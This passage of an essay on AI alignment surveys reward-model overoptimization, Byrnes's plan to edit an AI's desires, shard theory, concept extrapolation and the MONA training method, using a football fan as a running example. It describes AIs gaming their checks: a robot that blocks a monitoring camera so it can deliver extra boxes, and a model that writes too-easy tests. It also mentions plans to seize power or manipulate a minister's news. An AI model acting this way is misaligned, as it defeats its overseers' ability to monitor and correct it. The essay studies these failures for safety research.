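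Ordinary inaccuracy is much less harmful. Suppose each plan's score is its true value plus an independent error, and both follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The highest-scoring of 10 plans then has an average score of about 2.2 and an average true value of 1.1, while the highest-scoring of 1,000 has an average score of 4.6 and an average true value of 2.3. The chosen plan's score is twice its true value on average, but searching more widely still finds better plans. Wider search does harm when large errors are more common than a bell curve allows, as they are if a few strange plans get very high scores despite being bad.

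Skade and Byrnes disagreed about how much this matters. Skade wanted a preference that would stay safe even if it "could be superintelligently/unboundedly optimized". Byrnes rejected this framing because a particular agent does the optimising, and it uses only methods that it wants to use. By that reasoning, an AI that cares about human control wouldn't want to search for plans that merely look like human control. Skade wasn't persuaded. He thought that multiplying a score for the task by a score for how well people remain in control would give a function with maxima that nobody wants. An AI strong enough to be useful would probably also search hard enough to reach them.

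Byrnes's point is a good answer to the idea of an AI attacking its own concepts. But it doesn't help when the AI comes across a plan and honestly misjudges it, and the one-in-1,000 calculation doesn't depend on any bad intent.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. A *reward model* is a network that learns to predict which of a language model's answers people prefer. Since asking people about every answer would cost too much, they let one large reward model stand in for human judgement and trained smaller ones to imitate it. They then generated n answers to a question, picked the one that a small model liked best, and looked up its score from the large model. The results closely fitted the formula

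true score = d(α − βd), with d² = ln n − (n − 1)/n.

Here d measures how far the selection moves the answers from the language model's usual ones. The numbers α and β depend on the small model and its training. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the formula gives:

| Answers to choose from | True score of the chosen answer |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.83 |
| 100 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 0.95 |
| 100,000 | 0.61 |
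| 1,000,000 | 0.38 |

Choosing from more answers at first improves the chosen answer and later makes it worse, even though the small reward model's score keeps rising. Larger reward models and more training data reduced this decline. The experiment tested single answers and treated another network's scores as their true quality, so its numbers don't apply to century-long plans. But there is no obvious reason why a model that scores long plans would be harder to fool.

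AI companies commonly limit the problem by penalising a model for straying far from behaviour that people have already rated. In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025), Byrnes argues that this won't work for the AIs he has in mind. He expects them to need unusual strategies that nobody has rated, partly to compete with AIs that have escaped human control.

### How a concept could become motivating

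A high match score alone doesn't amount to a desire, because the fan can recognise a missed train very well without wanting to miss one. Byrnes's account of what turns a match into a desire comes from his theory of *brain-like AGI*, a future AI that has roughly the breadth of human abilities and learns the way he thinks brains do.

*Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* describes two learning processes in such an AI. One builds the world model from what the AI observes. The other adjusts the AI's desires to fit a built-in reward function, which in people includes pain, food and various social drives. Learning that Kampala is the capital of Uganda changes your world model but not your desires. If you try a new activity and enjoy it, you start wanting to do it again.

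In Byrnes's model, desires attach to concepts. Every concept has a *valence*, a number for how good or bad it seems, and a plan is a thought made up of several concepts. As a simplification, he takes the valence of a thought to be a weighted average of the valences of its parts. Suppose that at breakfast the fan has these two thoughts:

| Thought | Concepts in it, with weight and valence | Total |
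|---|---|---|
| Go to the game | The game (0.6, +8), the train (0.2, 0), the cold (0.2, −5) | 3.8 |
| Work in the garden | The garden (0.7, +5), some quiet (0.3, +3) | 4.4 |

She picks up her spade. Then a player she has admired since childhood says on the radio that nothing in life beats a home match. She learns nothing new about football from this, but the game's valence rises to 10, the first total becomes 5.0, and she decides to go to the match instead.

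The weight of 0.6 acts as the match score here, because it reflects how strongly her plan evokes the concept of going to the game. When the league cancels the game, its valence stays at 10. But the thought of riding on to the stadium now contains wet steps instead of the game, so the thought's total drops sharply and she gets off the train. The model therefore handles the cancellation without any rule about giving up.

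In March 2023 Byrnes turned this into a plan, which he called mediocre, for making an AI safe. Researchers would look inside the AI for a concept such as "human flourishing" and edit its valence to make it a very strong desire. They would then turn off the process that updates desires, or limit it so that this desire can't fade and no other can become as strong. They wouldn't have to define flourishing, because the AI would already have learned the concept from books and videos. *We have promising alignment plans with low taxes*, by another researcher, describes this as one of the two most specific and practical plans its author had found.

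Byrnes argues that the AI wouldn't fool itself into believing that people were flourishing, because it would have to plan to do so and would judge that plan by its current desires. Likewise, the fan doesn't want a drug that would make her believe she had been to the match. A commenter replied that people do deceive themselves, and gave the example of bodybuilders who inject oil to make their muscles look bigger.

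If the edited concept is the only thing with any valence, the AI may neglect everything else, such as recharging its batteries. Byrnes suggested letting useful steps gain some valence too, as buying a ticket becomes pleasant for someone who enjoys football. But the AI could end up pursuing those steps for their own sake. Byrnes hoped the original desire would stay much stronger, but admitted he didn't know whether it would.

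Finding the right concept is also difficult. Researchers could play the AI videos in which people talk about human flourishing and note which parts of the network respond, but those parts might represent "somebody is saying these words" rather than flourishing itself. "I am being helpful" is harder to find, because researchers would have to observe the AI being sincerely helpful, and an AI that was only pretending would behave the same way. "The humans will remain in control" is probably between the two in difficulty, because it describes people's situation and not the AI's motives.

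### Caring about the game or about its score

Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, argued in 2022 against building an AI in which one part proposes plans in order to get high ratings from another part. In his example, a mother whose son is goofing off at school could make him care either about working hard or about doing whatever she would judge to be hard work. If he cares about her judgment, he has a reason to look for her blind spots, because he gains whenever he finds something that would impress her without any effort. He has no such reason if he cares about working hard.

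Turner thought there was about a 95 per cent chance that nobody will train a grader able to withstand a planner of similar intelligence. He also thought the arrangement wasteful, because the planner works to fool the grader, which in turn works to resist it.

His alternative draws on *shard theory*, which he developed with others. In this theory, rewards during learning build up many separate influences on decisions, called shards, each active in particular situations. In Turner's story, the second boy meets his friends before school and hears them discussing a video game. His world model predicts that the conversation will make him daydream in the maths lesson. Daydreaming conflicts with his shard for working hard, so he looks for an excuse to leave. He never compares all possible plans or tries to find the one he would rate highest.

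The fan is like this boy. She compares the game with the garden and picks the better one. If one plan in 1,000 can fool her scorer, she has a 0.2 per cent chance of being fooled when she considers only two plans. Turner accepts that people grade their plans in this sense, but he objects to making a high grade the planner's goal.

In Byrnes's sketch, step 4 just picks the highest-scoring plan on the list, so the AI doesn't need to want high scores. But the risk returns in step 1 if the part that generates plans learns from which ones get chosen. It will gradually produce more plans of whatever kind scores well, and the filtered-news plan scores extremely well. Turner's argument is therefore strongest against versions of the sketch where training shapes the list of plans, and any efficient version would probably work that way.

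Some commenters thought Turner had overstated the problem. One said that trying to get a million dollars is very different from trying to convince yourself that you have a million dollars, and that an agent with an internal score need not confuse the two. Another argued that planning against a learned score is sometimes the only option, because a system facing a new problem may have nobody to imitate and no chance to practise, and must rely on its own estimate of what would be good.

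Shards also need concepts. In the story, the boy's shard responds to how much he expects to learn that day, which is a quantity in his world model. A football shard would have to respond to how far a plan amounts to going to the game, and stay inactive in the case of the woman with the crates. Under shard theory, the agent uses its match scores differently but still needs them.

### Acting from a practice

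The literary theorist Peli Grietzer has proposed a different structure, in which rational agents act from *practices* rather than aiming at final goals. A practice, such as mathematics, includes actions, habits and resources, along with standards for judging whether somebody has acted well. Good mathematicians want there to be more excellent mathematics, and they pursue this by doing mathematics excellently, which includes teaching, publishing and asking better questions. They don't drug their colleagues to make them prove more theorems, even if it would work, because that isn't a mathematical way of promoting mathematics.

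In symbols, let q(a) be how well an action a meets the standards of the practice. An outcome-directed agent chooses whatever leads to the largest total of q in the future. An agent of Grietzer's kind considers only actions for which q(a) is itself high and, among these, favours those that help the practice to continue and grow. (This is a simplification, since he doesn't regard the two parts as separable.)

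An AI that treated respect for human control as a practice would reject the earlier plan of seizing power tomorrow in order to hand it back safely in year 99. It would reject the plan at the first step, because seizing power is not a respectful way to protect anyone's control, and it wouldn't have to weigh that step against the better odds in year 99. A practice extends over time in the sense that its standards apply to each action along the way as well as to the course of action as a whole.

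That makes them easier to apply to an unfinished plan, but not easier to learn. Something still has to judge whether an action is respectful or mathematical, and the AI could misjudge this too. Many small judgements may be safer than one big one, because a bad plan has to pass all of them. But a bad plan can consist entirely of steps that each look harmless, which was one of Skade's objections to Byrnes.

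Such standards also may not last. *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* considers AIs with motives like honesty and helpfulness alongside desires about future outcomes, and says they need both. One possible failure it lists is that the desires about outcomes will suppress the other motives in the long run.

### When the parts of a concept separate

All of these proposals rely on concepts that the AI learned in familiar circumstances. Armstrong uses the term *model splintering* for cases where the features behind a goal stop occurring together, and *concept extrapolation* for extending the concept to those cases. In the AXRP interview, he gives temperature as an example. The everyday idea of hot and cold developed into both a quantity in physics and the study of how warm things feel, and neither is the only correct extension of the original idea.

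"Going to the football game" splinters in the same way when the headset arrives, because a woman can then see the match live with her friends from her sofa. Before that, everybody who saw the match live among friends in a crowd was also inside the stadium, so a learner did not have to decide which of these features mattered.

Armstrong's formalism for this defines a world model as a set of features and a probability distribution over their values. When the AI acquires a new model, we translate between the old and new features and check whether the probabilities still agree. For example, the old model may imply that 100 per cent of people who watch live with friends are inside the stadium. If the figure is 70 per cent in the new model, the concept has splintered. The method covers both minor changes, such as a car in a new colour, and revolutions in physics. Armstrong isn't sure that the formalism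 is useful except as an aid to thinking, and it doesn't determine which extension is right.

His practical proposal is for the AI to produce several candidate extensions and then ask people or choose cautiously. Suppose the match is nearly sold out, and the fan can either use a headset with her friends or sit alone in the stadium behind a pillar. The AI has three candidates for what "going to the game" meant:

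| Option | Being in the stadium | Seeing the match live | Sharing it with friends | Average | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Headset with friends | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.63 | 0.04 |
| Seat behind a pillar, alone | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.57 | 0.14 |

The average favours the headset. As a placeholder for something better, Armstrong suggests adding the logarithms of the scores, which ranks options in the same order as multiplying the scores. That favours the pillar, because it avoids an option that scores almost zero under one of the candidates. The fan may well think the pillar is the wrong choice, in which case asking her would have been better than being cautious.

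Caution also fails if two candidate extensions are exact opposites. The interviewer, Daniel Filan, imagined wanting a high bank balance. One could extend this to always wanting it high, or to wanting it high until the Bitcoin blockchain reaches a certain length and low from then on. No compromise between the two makes sense after that point. Armstrong replied that one should ignore such reversals unless what the person does or wants provides some evidence for them.

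There are far more candidates than the table suggests. Armstrong describes a task in which each picture shows the same digit handwritten twice, one above the other. People see two features, the top digit and the bottom digit. But a computer could classify the pictures by the upper left curve of either zero, or by hundreds of other fragments. Unlabelled pictures show which candidates are worth considering. If the computer later sees many pictures with a zero above a one, those pictures show that "top digit" and "bottom digit" are the features that vary independently. In the same way, a learner needs recordings of people in headsets, even unlabelled ones, to notice that place and company can now vary independently.

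Armstrong's team also built a test with pictures of faces. In the training pictures, smiling people always have the word "happy" written across them and the others have "sad". The system is then shown pictures in which the face and the word disagree, and must produce both possible meanings of the label. Armstrong reported in 2022 that standard training methods could do this, which he hadn't been sure of beforehand.

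*ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* (Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025) describes a later method that trains several classifiers to agree on all the labelled examples but confidently disagree on some of the unlabelled ones. On tests where two features always coincided in training, it matched or outperformed earlier methods. These tests mostly involve a few clearly distinct alternatives, such as a face and a word. A concept like going to the game could be generalized in dozens of ways, and somebody would have to choose among the resulting classifiers.

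Armstrong is more hopeful about a related worry. An AI that learns from videos of happy people might try to fill the universe with such videos, since "videos of happy people" fits its training data perfectly. He thinks "the people in the videos are happy" is one of the simplest alternatives for any AI with a good world model, so ruling out the first interpretation leaves something close to what we want. He says he believes this strongly but hasn't proved it.

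He also sees corrigibility as a case of concept extrapolation. People have plenty of experience with well-meaning assistants who have human-level abilities, and a corrigible AI would extend the concept of a well-meaning assistant to something far more capable than any person.

### Byrnes's growing doubt

Concept extrapolation became Byrnes's main reason for losing confidence in his 2023 plan. In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, he describes two options for designers, both bad. If the AI keeps adjusting its desires to fit its reward function, it will eventually exploit every mistake in that function. For instance, if the reward includes feedback from people, the AI might kidnap their families to get better feedback. Designers can avoid this by stopping the adjustments early, as the 2023 plan does, but the AI's desires are then unstable because they rest on a bundle of associations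 that changes as the AI learns.

Byrnes gives the example of an AI that wants to be helpful and considers persuading an unhappy religious fundamentalist to give up their faith. This fits some associations of helpfulness very well and others badly. A person would think it over, repeatedly checking how each aspect feels, and reach a view. Byrnes doesn't know what the AI would do. It might form a preference more or less at random, or dislike every option and do nothing. It might also replace the confused concept with new ones, which would start with a valence of zero, leaving the AI indifferent to the matter.

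He thinks people underestimate this problem because of an illusion. "Human flourishing" is largely another word for "good". When we ask whether a strange future counts as flourishing, we consult our own sense of what is good, so the concept seems to extend easily to new situations. An AI that learned the concept only as a pattern has no such sense to consult.

"Going to the football game" is useful for testing this because it is hardly a value term. People's moral sense gives them little help in deciding whether the headset counts, and they hesitate and disagree. If Byrnes is right, an AI would be in the same position with "flourishing".

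A commenter doubted that AIs have nothing to consult, because models like Claude Opus already reason in detail about fairly unfamiliar situations, using moral intuitions they got somewhere in training. The commenter also thought that much of people's morality is learned from culture rather than built in, since for most of history almost nobody objected to slavery, even when they saw it every day. Byrnes anticipated part of this in a footnote, where he argues that the strange scenarios people put to language models aren't truly new to them, because the internet is full of science fiction and readers' reactions to it. He compares a truly new situation to today's world as seen by an ancient Egyptian.

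The disagreement is partly about how different the future will be, which we can't settle by studying present models. For a plan about next Saturday, the commenter seems to have the stronger argument, since language models are trained on text about headsets and about what people miss when they aren't in the crowd. But Byrnes is worried about an AI whose own inventions create new situations.

One possible solution is a concept with sharp boundaries, which the natural latents of the previous section might provide. Byrnes doesn't think this is hopeless, but he knows of no concept that is sharp in every future an AI could bring about, safe for a powerful AI to pursue single-mindedly, and also useful for protecting society against other AIs. People disagree about how badly things would go without such a concept. Byrnes leans towards expecting obvious disasters rather than gradual mistakes, but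 concedes that this is a "vibe" without much argument behind it.

In May 2026 he raised a difficulty with control in particular. Human goals are partly undetermined and easy to influence, he writes in *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, and it is very hard to find a principled line between advising somebody and manipulating them. An AI that scores plans on whether "the humans will remain in control" has to draw that line somewhere, as does any mathematical measure of human power like the one in CAST. In the filtered-news plan, for example, choosing what a minister reads is an ordinary part of an adviser's job, but at some point it becomes a takeover.

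In *My AGI safety research* (2025), his review of that year's work, Byrnes still lists the 2023 plan's approach of intervening on an AI's desires as one of his two ideas for a solution.

### Learned judges of whole courses of action

Researchers have begun to use learned models to judge how an AI carries out a task, not just whether it succeeds. In *Task Success is not Enough*, Guan and colleagues (2024) collected videos of robots that reach their goal in undesirable ways, such as crushing bread while picking it up. They used large vision-language models, including GPT-4V, to identify the faults. The models identified many of them, but also reported some that weren't in the videos.

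A judge like this can be useful as a critic if a person checks its reports. Using it as the only source of reward is riskier, because a robot trained on that reward will drift towards behaviour whose flaws the judge doesn't detect.

Farquhar and colleagues (2025) change what the judge's score is used for. Their method, *MONA*, stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". In ordinary reinforcement learning, the training process gives an action credit for all the rewards that follow it:

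credit(a₁) = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

With MONA, an action gets credit only for its immediate reward and for an overseer's approval:

credit(a₁) = r₁ + approval(a₁).

The overseer looks ahead and judges whether an action seems like a good step towards the goal. The AI therefore learns to take steps that make sense to the overseer, and it gets no extra reward if a step helps in a way the overseer didn't foresee.

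One MONA experiment uses a gridworld based on an old example by Armstrong. A robot gets a point for each box it pushes into a hole, but its owners want only one box delivered. A camera monitors the hole and ends the episode when it detects a box going in. With ordinary training, the robot learns to block the camera with one box and then deliver others. Blocking the camera brings no immediate reward, but ordinary training gives it credit for the additional points that follow. With MONA, blocking the camera gets credit only if the overseer approves of it, and the overseer sees no good reason for it, so the robot learns to deliver just one box.

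In another experiment, a language model wrote tests for a piece of software, then wrote the software, and was rewarded if the software passed. Ordinary training taught it to write tests that were too easy. MONA did not reward the test-writing step for the software's later success, so the model had no incentive to write easy tests.

Approval in MONA is close to a match score for part of a plan. The overseer judges an unfinished course of action by what it appears to be leading to, much as people judge that the woman on the 1:05 train is going to the game. The AI can still fool the overseer within a single step, but it can't learn from much later rewards to take a series of innocent-looking steps that together deceive the overseer.

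It also can't discover a very good sequence that way. Suppose a football club gives priority for cup final tickets to people who bought a cheap membership the previous July. An assistant with ordinary training could learn to buy the membership after a few seasons of trial and error. An assistant trained with MONA would learn this only if the overseer already understood why buying one in July was a good idea. Farquhar and colleagues accept that their method may produce less capable AIs, and hope that an overseer with good foresight will keep the gap small.

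Byrnes expects the gap to be large for the systems that worry him most. In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, he argues that an AI without desires about the future would be too ineffective to count as AGI. The gridworld and software tests are too simple to show whether he is right, because in both the overseer could easily tell a sensible step from a bad one.
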